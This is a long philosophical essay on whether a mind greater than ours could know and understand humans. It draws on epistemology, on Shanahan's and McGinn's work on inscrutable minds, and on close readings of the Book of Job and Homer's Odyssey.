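# Whether a Mind Greater Than Ours Could Know and Understand Humans

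## What would it mean for a greater mind to know us?

A *greater mind* is one whose intellectual abilities exceed those of every human, whether it is divine, alien or artificial. Whether such a mind could know and understand humans is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge. Theologians have long asked it about God, Thomas Aquinas wrote at length in the thirteenth century about what angels can know, and in recent decades philosophers have asked it about machines.

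Whether humans can know what a greater mind thinks, what it wants and why it acts is a separate question from whether it can know humans, though the two are easily confused. An *inscrutable mind* is one whose thoughts and reasons humans cannot grasp, wholly or in part. This definition leaves open whether such a mind can grasp ours. There is an argument that if humans cannot know a mind, it cannot know them either. If that argument fails, there can be *one-way knowledge*, where A can know B but B cannot know A.

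### Five ways to know a person

Knowing someone can mean several different things, and even a friend can know us in one sense but not another. Constantine Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, quotes Elizabeth Anscombe on her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher whose work she translated. She supposed that she knew him well but was "very sure" that she did not understand him.

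Take a woman, Ruth, whose mother died in March. They had quarrelled over the sale of the family house and had not spoken for two years.

Someone might know facts about Ruth, such as the date of the death, what each of them said about the house, and how little she sleeps now. Philosophers call knowledge that something is the case *propositional knowledge*, and it includes knowledge of facts about her mind. Her brother knows that she is angry and that she is sorry, and he could write both facts down for a stranger, who would then know them too.

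Someone can predict Ruth's behaviour very well without fully understanding it. Her mother used to telephone on Sunday evenings, and Ruth now lets the phone ring on Sundays. A neighbour who has heard it through the wall for six weeks can predict that she won't answer on the seventh Sunday, without knowing anything about her mother. In a late remark that Sandis quotes, Wittgenstein asks whether we might learn from experience how a man will react and still not be able to follow him.

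Following Ruth, in that sense, means explaining what she does by her reasons, by showing that it makes sense given what she believes and wants. She refused to speak at the funeral because she thought that praise from her would be a lie and that the truth would hurt her father. Lack of sleep may also help to explain the refusal, but only as a cause, since she did not weigh it in deciding.

A doctor who has never lost anyone could have all of this but would still lack *phenomenal knowledge* of grief. Phenomenal knowledge is knowledge of what an experience is like for the one who has it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that humans lack it about bats. Ruth's grief includes relief, and then shame at the relief, and a person can learn that she feels this mixture without learning how it feels.

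A bereavement counsellor who has sat with two hundred estranged daughters, and was once one herself, would know the usual facts, course and reasons, and how it feels. But on the first morning she would not yet know Ruth. She would not guess that Ruth laughs at the cruel family jokes about her mother and cries at the bank. She would know the type, and knowing Ruth as an individual takes more than that. Sandis ties this further knowledge to biography, writing that "to understand a person is to understand a whole life". He draws this partly from a 1949 letter in which Wittgenstein told the economist Piero Sraffa that, to see why some people can hardly understand each other, one has to think of how their whole lives differ, and not of the few occasions on which they meet.

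Sandis thinks this is a separate kind of knowledge, though one could argue that knowing Ruth is just knowing a very large number of facts about her, together with her reasons. He would say that someone who "gets" Ruth can pass on information about her, but that the information alone will not make the listener get her too unless the listener already has enough in common with her. How much they need to have in common matters a good deal when the listener is a god or a machine.

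### More of the same, or something else

"Greater" is ambiguous as well. It might mean having more of the abilities that humans have. Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, define a superintelligent AI as one that can exceed the best human-level intelligence in every field, including social skills. On that definition, a superintelligent AI handles people better than any person does, so the definition nearly assumes a conclusion that needs an argument. It seems better to leave skill with people out of the definition and ask about it separately.

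Much of the case for expecting minds greater than ours is quantitative. Schneider and Mandik note that neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, roughly ten million times slower than a microprocessor. But they warn that faster processing and more operations need not amount to a greater form of intelligence.

The other possibility is a mind whose abilities differ in kind from ours. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Murray Shanahan (2012) uses the term AI+, which the philosopher David Chalmers coined for AI above human level, but excludes anything one could get just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. Shanahan, who works on both AI and philosophy, tries to describe an example by imagining a society of artificial creatures that regularly split and merge, with enough time in between to finish a train of thought. They could investigate the world rationally, but would have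 little use for the idea of a lasting self and perhaps no reason to fear losing one.

One of Shanahan's creatures might outthink every human and yet have nothing in its life that corresponds to a mother. Unlike a mind that simply has more of our abilities, it may not have all the abilities we do.

### Degrees of unknowable

In the weakest sense, a mind is unknowable if nobody understands it yet, even if it could be understood with more study. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) gives an imagined example in which explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon with an odd pattern of heat inside it. Scientists work out that the heat is the trace of a computation and, after much study, find two processes in it. One simulates a world of objects with its own physics, and the other steers a single object around that world, like an animal with a body. Engineers then insert an object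 of their own and control it from outside, so that a human can enter the simulated world and meet whatever is there. Shanahan calls this engineering an encounter.

A mind could also be too complex for us to understand, even if we had every concept needed to describe it. A modest example is a computer-checked proof millions of lines long. Each step is easy and a machine can verify them all, but no mathematician can see why the theorem is true. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish representing something accurately from grasping the representation intuitively. We might have the true theory of a greater mind and never feel that we understood it. This limit is also somewhat flexible. *The end of inquiry?* asks whether science would end abruptly or gradually bog down, and argues that measuring a single unassisted brain is uninformative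 because people think with tools and with one another.

The strongest meaning is that we cannot, even in principle, understand a mind. The philosopher Colin McGinn gives the standard definition in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory exactly when its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. No amount of time or teaching would help them, but electrons are real all the same. McGinn was mainly concerned with the link between brain and consciousness, which he thinks humans can never understand. He also remarks in passing that theologians used to concede that humans are closed to some properties of God. Since a mind is closed only to particular properties or theories, we could be unable to grasp some of a greater mind's reasons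 and still easily understand others.

According to Vlerick and Boudry, a claim of closure requires a limit that lies in the knower, holds in principle, and is complete. The first condition rules out facts beyond the edge of the visible universe, since any creature in our position would miss those too. They think McGinn falls short of his own standard because his evidence is our bafflement, which shows only that we have no intuitive grasp. That seems right, and it applies equally to greater minds.

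It may be very hard to tell from the inside which degree one is facing. Schneider and Mandik imagine the year 2250, when enhanced humans announce solutions they find obvious to the mind-body problem and the problem of free will, but people who have refused enhancement hear gibberish. The unenhanced cannot tell whether they are cognitively closed to the solutions or the enhanced humans were badly engineered.

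In all these cases the trouble comes from a lack of knowledge or ability. Wittgenstein's remark in the *Philosophical Investigations*, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," points to a different source, since the lion is not cleverer than we are. Shanahan takes it to mean that understanding depends on a shared form of life, which covers biology, values and culture, and he asks how much more inscrutable an AI+ would be. The remark is not about hidden thoughts. Wittgenstein held that we would not necessarily understand a man even if he expressed everything within him, and that God, looking into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Sandis reads the barrier as a matter of degree, because humans share birth, hunger, thirst and death with other animals, though not marriage or religion, and an attempt at understanding can start from what they share. Wittgenstein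 did not say whether the lion would understand us.

A greater mind might have nothing in common with us. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, plots possible minds by their likeness to humans and their capacity for consciousness. He finds no minds that combine rich consciousness with almost no human likeness, and calls this empty region the void of inscrutability. He rejects the idea that an entity whose behaviour nobody could ever make sense of might be conscious in some way closed to us. On his view, the word "conscious" gets its use from dealings between creatures in a shared world, so where no such dealings are possible, there is no hidden fact for the word to describe. McGinn would say that there may well be such a fact and that we are badly placed to reach it. If Shanahan is right, and if the same holds for "knows" as for "conscious" (which would take a further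 argument), then we can sensibly ask whether a greater mind knows us only if that mind is not totally inscrutable. McGinn's realism allows the question even for a totally inscrutable mind.

### The infant and the honeybee

One-way knowledge is familiar from ordinary life. A parent knows a four-month-old in ways that the infant cannot know the parent. The parent knows facts about the baby, such as when she last ate and what she weighs, and can predict within minutes when she will wake. The parent also knows her well as an individual, and can often pick out her cry and knows what settles her, even though it never settled her brother.

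It is more doubtful whether the parent knows the infant's reasons. The infant cries because she is hungry, but hunger is only half of a reason, and it is unclear whether she also believes that crying brings milk. Shanahan, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, places infants among the creatures that cannot yet distinguish how things seem from how they are. The parent was once an infant too, but does not remember what it was like. The infant also knows some things about the parent. She recognises the parent's voice and comes to expect being lifted, though she cannot understand the parent's reasons for leaving at six every morning. It therefore helps to specify which kind of knowledge is meant when claiming that one mind knows another but is not known in return.

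An ethologist, a biologist who studies animal behaviour, has a more lopsided relation with a honeybee. A forager that has found food performs a waggle dance on the comb. The angle of her waggle run from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the longer the run lasts, the farther away the food is. Karl von Frisch worked this out in the 1940s, and anyone with a protractor and a stopwatch can now estimate where the flowers are and where the bees that follow the dance will search.

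Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes a critic who complains that Wittgenstein might have thought differently about the lion if he had got off his couch and watched some animals. An ethologist who has watched them has gained facts and can make predictions. She can also explain why bees dance by what natural selection favoured, but that is not a reason the bee has. It remains doubtful whether there is anything it is like for a bee to dance. A numbered tag lets her follow bee 41 for a whole season, but she still doesn't know it as Ruth's brother knows Ruth.

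Neither case applies easily to a greater mind knowing a human. Ruth has her own account of what happened with her mother, and she can revise it or lie about it. The ethologist and the bee both have bodies and share a distant ancestry. Shanahan considers present language models more exotic to us than a bee, an octopus or a cat, despite their fluency, because they lack both.

The Book of Job and the *Odyssey* are useful places to start because together they cover both senses of "greater". The God of Job is beyond human understanding, yet Job says that God knows the path he takes. The gods of the *Odyssey* differ from humans mostly in degree: they live forever, travel fast and quarrel over mortals they call by name. In each poem a man suffers while a greater mind watches, so we can ask in each scene what that mind knows about him.

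## What does the Book of Job say about being known by God?

*The Book of Job* (Jewish Publication Society translation, 1917) begins with Job, a rich man in the land of Uz who is "whole-hearted and upright" (1:1). He has ten children, seven thousand sheep and three thousand camels. Satan, whose name is the ordinary Hebrew word for an accuser, comes before God with the "sons of God", a kind of heavenly court. God proudly points Job out to him. Satan answers that Job is pious because God rewards him, and God lets him test this. In a single day, Job loses his herds and all ten children to raiders, fire and a great wind. When he still does not curse God, Satan covers him in boils.

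Three friends come to comfort Job. For most of the book they tell him that he must have sinned, and he insists that he has not. A younger man, Elihu, joins the argument. Then God speaks out of a whirlwind, and Job submits. God rebukes the three friends, doubles Job's livestock and gives him ten new children, but nobody ever tells him about Satan.

In *Questions on the Book of Job*, Harvey (2022) dates the biblical book to about the sixth or fifth century BCE. He thinks an editor added the simple prose opening and ending to a set of speeches in difficult verse. If so, different writers wrote God's confident description of Job in the opening and God's speech from the whirlwind, and they may not have agreed about what God knows.

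### Why test a man you already know?

God's description of Job at 1:8 repeats the narrator's almost word for word, so within the story God is right about Job's character. Satan does not dispute this description but questions Job's reasons, asking, "Doth Job fear God for nought?" (1:9). Watching Job while he is rich cannot show whether he loves God or God's gifts, because he would offer the same sacrifices either way. Taking the gifts away might show which he loves. Job has a similar problem with his children. He cannot see their thoughts, so after their feasts he makes an offering for each of them in case they have blasphemed "in their hearts" (1:5).

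One answer to whether God needed to see the result of Job's test is that he already knew it and the test was for others. Harvey quotes Augustine, the fifth-century bishop, as holding that Job suffered to demonstrate his righteousness and not for his sins. Satan does need convincing. But the friends, who doubt Job far more loudly, never hear of the demonstration, and God himself complains that Satan moved him to destroy Job "without cause" (2:3).

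It is also possible that God did not know what Job would do. He describes Job's character but never says how Job will act once he is ruined. Someone could know that a man fears God without knowing how much suffering that fear will survive. The story allows this reading but does not require it. God also asks Satan where he has come from (1:7), and hardly anyone would take that question to mean that God did not know.

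The Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, in *Answer to Job* (1952), suggests a third possibility, that God knew Job was loyal but failed to use that knowledge. Jung calls God by his Hebrew name, Yahweh, and says he could have settled the matter beyond doubt by consulting his own omniscience. People often fail in a similar way, as when a man who knows his brother is honest hears a rumour and checks whether anything has been stolen. Jung is not quite consistent, since he first calls Yahweh convinced of Job's loyalty and later says that handing Job over proves Yahweh doubted him. Perhaps both can be true of someone whose suspicions are unaffected by what he knows. In any case, having knowledge is different from using it, and a mind that knows a vast amount might still use it badly.

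It is Satan who predicts, twice, that Job will blaspheme, and he is wrong both times. He has been "going to and fro in the earth" (1:7), so he has presumably seen a great many people, and he bases his predictions on a theory that a man will give up everything he has to save his life (2:4). He knows humans as a type, as the bereavement counsellor knew estranged daughters, without knowing Job himself.

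### The watcher and the eyes of flesh

Job, sitting in the ashes, feels that God is always watching him. "What is man," he asks, that God should "try him every moment" (7:17–18)? Harvey reads this as a parody of Psalm 8, where the same question expresses wonder that God should bother with humans. Job wants God to look away long enough for him to swallow his spittle (7:19), and he calls God "Thou watcher of men" (7:20).

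Job's complaints do not cast doubt on how much God observes. He did not always mind being watched, and he remembers with longing the days "when God watched over me" (29:2). He now resents both what the watching leads to and the idea of him that seems to lie behind it. He asks whether he is "a sea, or a sea-monster," that God should set a guard on him (7:12), which suggests that someone can watch a man constantly and still mistake him for something he is not.

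In chapter 10 Job turns his complaint into an argument. He asks God, "Hast Thou eyes of flesh? or seest Thou as man seeth?" (10:4). A human judge has to investigate because he sees only the outside of people, and he has only a few decades to do it. Job assumes that God has neither limitation, so he asks why God searches for his sin (10:6) when God already knows how things stand. God must want something other than information, and Job can't think what. This is the same puzzle that the wager raised, though Job doesn't know about the wager.

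Translations differ on exactly what Job thinks God knows. In the 1917 version, God knows that Job "shall not be condemned" (10:7), which seems inconsistent with Job's remark a few verses earlier that he will be condemned (9:29). In the version Jung's translator uses, God knows that Job is not guilty. Job is then accusing God of condemning a man God knows is innocent, which better explains his anger.

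Job assumes that a God without eyes of flesh sees more than humans do, but such a God might also miss something, since Job feels his pain in his flesh. When Job wants his friends to understand him, he imagines them trading places with him, with their soul "in my soul's stead" (16:4). He never proposes this exchange to God. He does object that God "is not a man, as I am" (9:32), but his concern there is justice, since no court could bring the two of them together. The poet lets the reader wonder whether God, without a body, knows what pain feels like, but Job never raises the question.

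### "He knoweth the way that I take"

In chapter 22, Eliphaz, one of Job's friends, accuses him of believing that God cannot see what happens on earth: "What doth God know? Can He judge through the dark cloud?" (22:13). Job has said nothing of the kind, but the idea is natural, since clouds that keep us from seeing God should block his view too.

Job's reply is the clearest statement of one-way knowledge in the book. He looks for God ahead, behind, to the left and to the right and cannot find him (23:8–9), yet he says, "He knoweth the way that I take" (23:10). For Job, God can see through the cloud, though Job cannot. Distance doesn't explain why Job fails to perceive God, because he has already said that God passes right by him without his noticing (9:11).

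Job wants to bring his case to God's own seat, and he is confident that if he got there he would "understand what He would say" (23:5). So he does not think that he is cognitively closed to God's reasons, in McGinn's sense. He is ignorant of them because he cannot reach God or get an answer. His friend Zophar makes a much stronger claim, that the deep things of God are higher than heaven and beyond human finding out (11:7–8).

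Zophar and Job agree that God knows people. Zophar infers from this that God must have seen some guilt in Job that Job has overlooked (11:6, 11:11), but the reader knows he is wrong. Zophar has no access to what God knows. He sees what God does to Job, assumes that a mind so well informed would only do it for a good reason, and concludes that the reason must be something Job did.

In chapter 23, Job says that God knows his way, but he does not explain how he can tell this when he cannot find God to ask. He goes on to list the commandments he has kept (23:11–12), which suggests that the "way" God knows is mainly his conduct. He may be expressing a hope as much as reporting a fact. Job can consistently believe that God knows his way even though he cannot find God. But anyone who believes this claims to know one fact about God's mind, that God is aware of him, and so cannot also hold that God's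 mind is completely closed to him.

The verse ends with Job expecting, once God has tried him, to "come forth as gold". Fire can be used to test how much gold a lump contains or to refine the gold by burning off the rest. The image fits both uses, and the book never says which kind of trial Job undergoes. If it is a test, it is a way of learning about Job. But a trial that refines Job would produce the quality it then certifies, so God could already know perfectly well what Job was like and still have a use for it.

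By chapter 31 Job himself is asking to be tested. He says that God sees his ways and counts all his steps (31:4), but two verses later he asks God to weigh him in a just balance, "that God may know mine integrity" (31:6). If God has already counted every step, it is unclear why he would need to weigh Job. "Know" could mean "acknowledge" here, as a court might acknowledge innocence, since the chapter is one long oath of innocence and ends with Job's signature. I doubt that this is the whole meaning, because so much of the oath concerns things that Job's actions would not show. He swears that he has not secretly worshipped the sun or moon in his heart (31:26–27), or been glad when an enemy came to grief (31:29). He is asking God to know the reasons for actions that God has already seen. Satan had questioned those reasons, and Job does not know that the weighing he asks for took place in chapter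 1.

Job would also like to tell God the number of his steps (31:37), though he has just said that God counts them. God would learn nothing new from this, but Job wants to tell him himself.

### Out of the whirlwind

God answers Job with questions. He asks where Job was when God laid the earth's foundations (38:4), whether Job knows when the wild goats give birth and how many months they carry their young (39:1–2), and whether the wild ox will stay by Job's crib (39:9). God knows facts about these creatures and can predict what they will do. He also describes some animals almost from their own point of view. The wild ass scorns the noise of the city (39:7), the warhorse smells battle from far off and is not afraid (39:22–25), and young ravens without food "cry unto God" (38:41). God goes on to describe Behemoth and Leviathan, two huge beasts that no human can master, but he never mentions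 Job's dead children or his boils. Scerri notes this silence about Job's suffering in *The Problem of God in the Book of Job*.

On one reading, God understands Job completely and declines to explain. In the prologue he knows that Job is innocent and tells Satan so. He may have had to keep quiet during the test, because if Job had learned that heaven was watching to see whether he would serve God for nothing, he would have had something to gain by holding out. This does not explain why Job still learns nothing in the epilogue, after he has passed. Scerri finds in the book only the hint of an answer, which is that God is incomprehensible. But as The Millions' essay *Judging God* (2019) points out, readers know from the prologue why Job suffers, even if he doesn't. A reason that fits into two short chapters is not beyond human understanding, so on this matter at least God seems silent rather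 than incomprehensible. There could be a deeper reason behind the first one. Jung considers whether Yahweh prompted Satan to test Job in order to exalt him, but drops the idea because Yahweh could then have told Job so afterwards, which would have been only fair.

The same essay in The Millions takes a darker view, describing an "unempathetic God" who knows the sources of the sea but cannot imagine having a child die ("at least not yet", it adds, alluding to Christianity). I think the best evidence for this is the ending, not the speeches. Doubling Job's sheep makes up for the sheep he lost, but new children cannot make up for the loss of the first ten, who, as Harvey remarks, are still dead. Treating the new children as restitution misunderstands grief and ignores that each child was a particular person. The narrator seems to recognize this, since even after God restores Job's fortunes,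 Job's brothers and sisters come to eat with him and comfort him for "all the evil" that has befallen him (42:11).

Still, silence is weak evidence of ignorance. Harvey ends with a poem by the Hebrew poet Zelda, who begs God not to let millions of light years stand between himself and Job. Harvey reads her as fearing that God may fail to feel compassion, and he notes that the Hebrew word for compassion never occurs in the Book of Job. But phenomenal knowledge does not require compassion, since a torturer may know very well what pain is like.

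Harvey says that the gulf in the book is mostly cognitive, and that God cannot understand tiny humans any more than they can understand him. That would rule out one-way knowledge, but I don't think the passages he discusses go that far. In chapter 14 Job argues that it is unfair for an almighty being to put such a frail creature on trial, and God argues from the whirlwind that such a creature has no standing to judge him. Each denies the other's right to judge, but neither says that God fails to understand humans.

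Other readers think the speeches do answer Job, but indirectly. God sends rain "on a land where no man is" (38:26), where it can't be a reward for anyone. The biblical scholar Matitiahu Tsevat, whom Harvey quotes, concludes that the natural order and the moral order are separate, and that Job was wrong to look for reward or punishment in what happened to him. God also reuses Job's own words. When Job cursed the day of his birth, he wanted the night never to see "the eyelids of the morning" and called on those who can rouse Leviathan (3:8–9). God describes Leviathan at length and says his eyes are "like the eyelids of the morning" (41:18). Job asked whether he was a sea that needed a guard, and God describes shutting up the sea with doors and bars (38:8–11).

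The echoes of Job's words in God's speeches may show that God listened closely, or they may be only the work of the poet, who wrote both parts. God's question at 40:8 is firmer evidence that he listened: "Wilt thou condemn Me, that thou mayest be justified?" This fairly states Job's position, since Job can be innocent only if God has wronged him. The question shows that God has followed Job's argument, but not how much he knows of Job's pain.

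### Who spoke rightly?

Job's last speech can be read as surrender or defiance, because the translation of its final verse is uncertain. Job says he has uttered "things too wonderful for me, which I knew not" (42:3), and that he had only heard of God before but now sees him (42:5). In the 1917 version he then says, "I abhor my words, and repent, seeing I am dust and ashes" (42:6). The Millions essay reports that Edward Greenstein, a biblical scholar, instead has Job say that he is fed up and takes pity on "dust and ashes", meaning humanity. Greenstein thinks Job is parodying God. Harvey also finds defiance, but in Job's earlier promise to say no more (40:4–5), which takes back nothing.

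In the next verse God tells Eliphaz that he and his two friends have not spoken rightly of God, "as My servant Job hath" (42:7). Job has just admitted to speaking without knowledge, so it is unclear which of his words God means. If God means all of them, he is endorsing Job's claims that God knows Job's way and that God destroys the innocent and the wicked alike (9:22). Harvey is willing to accept this, and says that Job's accusation would then count as true religion. If God means only the last few verses, he is endorsing Job's confession of ignorance. On either reading the friends were wrong, most plainly about Job, because they had treated his suffering as a reliable sign of what God had seen in him.

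### Maimonides and Jung

The twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides, in *Guide for the Perplexed* (translated 1904), thinks that God's approval applies to Job's final words. He rejects the view of some rabbis that God simply overlooked what Job said in pain. In Part 3, chapter 22, he treats the story as a fiction written to set out different opinions about providence. In chapter 23, he says Job at first mistakenly believed that God made humans and then neglected them. This fits poorly with chapter 7 of Job, where Job complains that God watches him too closely. In Maimonides's reading, Job is righteous from the start but becomes wise only when God speaks to him from the whirlwind.

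Maimonides says that God's speech to Job describes only natural things. We cannot comprehend how the animals in it came to exist or where their properties come from, and they are unlike anything we make. We therefore have still less reason, he argues, to suppose that God governs them as we govern what is in our charge. Words such as "rule" and "providence" have "nothing in common but the name" when we use them of God and of ourselves. Maimonides takes this to be the main lesson of the book, and he extends it to knowledge, saying that we should not imagine God's knowledge is like ours.

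Maimonides therefore answers Job's question of whether God has eyes of flesh with a firm no. He also insists, quoting Elihu, that God sees everything people do (34:21–22), so he believes in one-way knowledge as firmly as Job does. But if God's knowledge shares only a name with ours, Job learns very little from hearing that God knows his way, and he cannot even ask whether God knows how his grief feels, because he would not know what he was asking. Maimonides could reply that saying God knows Job's way still denies that anything about Job escapes God, even though it doesn't tell us what God's knowledge is like. That reply is coherent, and it may be enough for an anxious believer who wonders whether God has noticed him, but it is less help to someone who wants God to understand him as a friend would.

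Jung, by contrast, uses "know" of God in its everyday sense and judges that God falls short. He calls his book a "purely subjective reaction", and it is about human images of God, not God himself. In those images Yahweh has unlimited power, which Jung thinks is why he lacks insight. A weak creature must keep its weakness in mind to survive, so it learns to reflect on itself. Nothing has ever resisted Yahweh long enough to make him do the same.

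Job resists God by refusing to say that he is guilty. Jung argues that Job comes to see two opposed sides in God, the persecutor and the advocate, because he appeals to a witness in heaven (16:19) against the God who is attacking him. God has not noticed this about himself, and Jung describes him as a personality that "cannot see its own back". Job therefore knows something about God that God does not know, and Jung concludes that God must now learn to know himself.

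Jung also offers an explanation for God's silence about Job's pain. He argues that Yahweh is quarrelling with his own doubt, which he has projected on to Job, and so "does not see Job and his situation at all". That is too strong, because God states Job's complaint accurately at 40:8. But humans also project their doubts on to other people, and this has nothing to do with a lack of intelligence or information. If a mind mistakes its own fears for facts about someone else, more power or more facts won't necessarily correct the mistake.

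Jung's account is hard to test against the poem. When Job submits, Jung suggests that he may be shrewdly hiding what he has seen, and when there is no sign of this hidden knowledge, Jung says that Job may not know he has it. By then, Jung is attributing his own insight into God to Job. His account does at least give Yahweh a motive for prying into human hearts, because Jung's Yahweh needs someone else to be conscious of him to be sure that he exists. Jung contrasts him with Zeus, who had no plans for human beings and wanted only their sacrifices.

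## What do the gods of the Odyssey know about humans?

Homer's *Odyssey* (A. T. Murray's translation, 1919) tells how Odysseus, king of the island of Ithaca, gets home from the war at Troy. The war lasted ten years and the journey takes ten more. He spends seven of those years on the island of Calypso, a minor goddess who wants to keep him as her husband. The sea god Poseidon hates Odysseus for blinding the Cyclops Polyphemus, Poseidon's son, but Athena, a goddess famous for cleverness, persuades her father Zeus to make Calypso release him. Meanwhile, more than a hundred suitors have moved into his house to court his wife, Penelope, and eat his livestock. He comes back disguised as a beggar and kills them with the help of his son Telemachus, and Penelope accepts him after testing him herself.

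According to Li (2022), classicists have traditionally separated the Greek gods from humans by immortality alone, a view that Li's thesis, *Becoming a God in Greek Thought*, tries to modify. The gods also have far greater powers, but many of these are human powers on a larger scale. Homer's gods move much faster than we do but often still have to travel, as Kearns (2006) points out in *The Gods in the Homeric epics*. A god who must be present to see an event can miss things.

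### Do the gods know everything?

In Book 4, Menelaus, a Greek king, tells Telemachus how contrary winds once stranded him on an island off Egypt. In his story he says twice that "the gods know all things" (4.379, 4.468), first to Eidothea, a friendly nymph, and then to her father Proteus, a sea god. Both times he asks which god is holding him there and how to get home. Between the two statements, he asks Eidothea to help him ambush Proteus, and worries that Proteus might see him first (4.395–396).

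The sea god Proteus knows about distant events but fails to notice men hidden among his own seals. Eidothea hides Menelaus and three companions on the beach under fresh sealskins, and Proteus comes ashore, counts them with his seals and suspects nothing (4.450–453). After they overpower him, he asks which god helped them plan the ambush (4.462–463). Although Menelaus has just fooled him, he replies that Proteus already knows (4.465). Proteus can then tell Menelaus that his brother Agamemnon has been murdered, and that Odysseus is weeping on Calypso's island (4.555–558).

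Poseidon misses a more important event, the other gods' decision to send Odysseus home, while he is away enjoying a sacrifice among the Ethiopians (1.22–26). He learns of it only on his way back, when he sees Odysseus on a raft and works out that the gods must have changed their minds in his absence (5.282–287).

The hardest case is Helios, the sun god, whose cattle Odysseus's crew kill and eat. Odysseus had warned them that Helios sees and hears everything (12.323), but Helios has to learn of the slaughter from his daughter Lampetia, who guards the herd (12.374–375). Ancient readers wondered why he needed a messenger. Mayhew (2020), in *Aristotle on Helios’ ‘Omniscience’ in Iliad 3 and Odyssey 12*, discusses three answers Aristotle gave. Helios may see everything but not all at once. Lampetia may be to Helios what eyesight is to a human, so that her report is his way of seeing. Or Odysseus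 may have been talking as people do when they administer an oath, where nobody expects an exact account of the god's powers. Mayhew notes that the first two answers conflict, since on the first Lampetia tells Helios what he has missed. The first seems the better of the two, because Helios says he used to enjoy the cattle when he climbed the sky and when he turned back towards the earth (12.379–381), which suggests that he wasn't always looking at them.

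Even a full view of the killing might not have told Helios why the men did it. He complains to Zeus that they acted insolently (12.379). But the wind had kept them on the island for a month, and they had run out of food (12.325–332). One of them, Eurylochus, argued that starvation is the worst way to die and proposed building Helios a temple when they got home (12.340–347). Helios mentions none of this. Perhaps he knows and doesn't care, or perhaps Lampetia left it out, but he shows no sign of having understood their reasons.

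Aristotle's third answer also works for passages he wasn't discussing, because people in the poem tend to call a god all-knowing when they want something, as when Menelaus wants directions or Odysseus wants his crew to leave the cattle alone. Later Odysseus calls Athena all-knowing when he is annoyed that she let Telemachus go abroad for news of his father instead of telling him herself (13.417–419). These lines are much weaker evidence of what the gods know than of what people say to them.

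### Athena and the Cretan story

In Book 13, sailors leave Odysseus asleep on the shore of Ithaca. When he wakes he doesn't recognise it, because Athena has covered it with mist. She comes to him as a young shepherd (13.221–225) and tells him where he is. He hides his joy and says that he is a fugitive from Crete who killed a man for trying to rob him, and that a Phoenician crew left him here with his treasure (13.256–286). Athena smiles, strokes him and turns into a tall woman (13.287–289). She says that even a god would have to be a cheat to outdo him (13.291–292). They are both experts in trickery, she says, since he is the best of mortals at planning and talking, and she is famous among the gods for her cunning (13.296–299).

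Athena needs no special insight to see through Odysseus's lie, since she already knew who he was. She enjoys watching him do what she would have done. Kearns thinks Homer is explaining in these lines that Athena favours Odysseus because he is intelligent and devious like her.

Athena then uses what she knows of Odysseus to predict what he will do. Any other man would have rushed home to see his wife and children, she says, but he will want to test his wife first (13.333–336). This prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because only twenty-five lines earlier she ordered him not to tell any man or woman that he was back (13.308–309). He would just be obeying her if he kept his identity from Penelope. And when she describes the suitors, he exclaims that without her warning he would have died in his own hall as Agamemnon did (13.383–385), so he might have walked straight in if left to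 himself.

Athena says that Odysseus loves deceitful tales from the bottom of his heart (13.295), and there is better evidence for this in the last book. By then the suitors are dead, and Odysseus goes to find his old father, Laertes, on his farm. He no longer needs to hide who he is, but he decides to test Laertes anyway. He gives a false name, claims to have once had Odysseus as a guest, and keeps this up until Laertes is pouring dust over his head in grief (24.235–317). Athena did not tell him to do this, so she seems to have been right about him.

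The likeness also helps Odysseus to know Athena. When she teases him for not recognising her, he answers that even a very wise mortal would find it hard to recognise her on meeting her, because she takes any shape she likes (13.312–313). Gods do not have this trouble with one another, and Calypso knows Hermes on sight although he lives far away (5.77–80). But Odysseus is complaining about Athena's disguise, and he doesn't find her thoughts beyond him. Even after she has told him who she is, he suspects her of lying about Ithaca to make fun of him (13.324–328), and she has to clear the mist and point out the harbour to convince him. He is wrong, but the suspicion is sensible, since she has just been posing as a shepherd.

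Sharing Odysseus's cunning does not make Athena understand everything he has been through. She says that she always stands by him and guards him (13.300–301). He replies that after Troy fell he never saw her on his ship, and that he wandered for years with a "stricken heart" (13.318–321). She answers that she always knew he would get home, and that she did not want to fight her uncle Poseidon (13.339–343). Odysseus had only a prophet's word that he might get home (11.104–115), and she says nothing about what those years of uncertainty were like for him. This may be tact, or she may not have thought of it. *Ogygie to Ithake*, a chapter published by Harvard's Center for Hellenic Studies, makes the related observation that Athena and Poseidon each engage with only one facet of Odysseus.

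### What puzzles Calypso

Calypso also knows how suspicious Odysseus is. When she offers to let him go, he fears a trap and makes her swear that she means him no harm. She smiles, strokes him and calls him a rogue (5.180–183). Thomas Van Nortwick, in his notes for the Dickinson College Commentaries (2024), compares this to the scene with Athena.

In Book 5, Calypso asks Odysseus whether he really wants to leave at once. If he knew how much trouble lay ahead, she says, he would stay with her and be immortal, however much he longs for his wife, and surely she is no worse looking than Penelope (5.203–213). Odysseus agrees that Penelope is less beautiful and that she will grow old and die. He says he still wants to go home, and if some god wrecks him again he will endure it (5.215–224).

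This tells her what he wants but not why. Van Nortwick describes Calypso as "genuinely baffled", and thinks Odysseus could not have explained his choice without offending her. She already knew that he longs for Penelope every day, because she says so herself, but she has no reason that would make the longing sensible to her.

Immortality alone doesn't explain why Calypso can't see why Odysseus would refuse to live forever without aging. Athena is immortal too, and she understands quite a lot about homesickness. She tells Zeus that Odysseus would be glad to see even the smoke rising from his own country, and that he wants to die (1.57–59). Plenty of mortals would also be as puzzled as Calypso. Proteus tells Menelaus that he will not die, because his wife is a daughter of Zeus, and that the gods will send him to the Elysian plain, where life is easy (4.561–569). Menelaus doesn't object. Van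 Nortwick contrasts the two men, since Menelaus will get the kind of life that Odysseus refuses.

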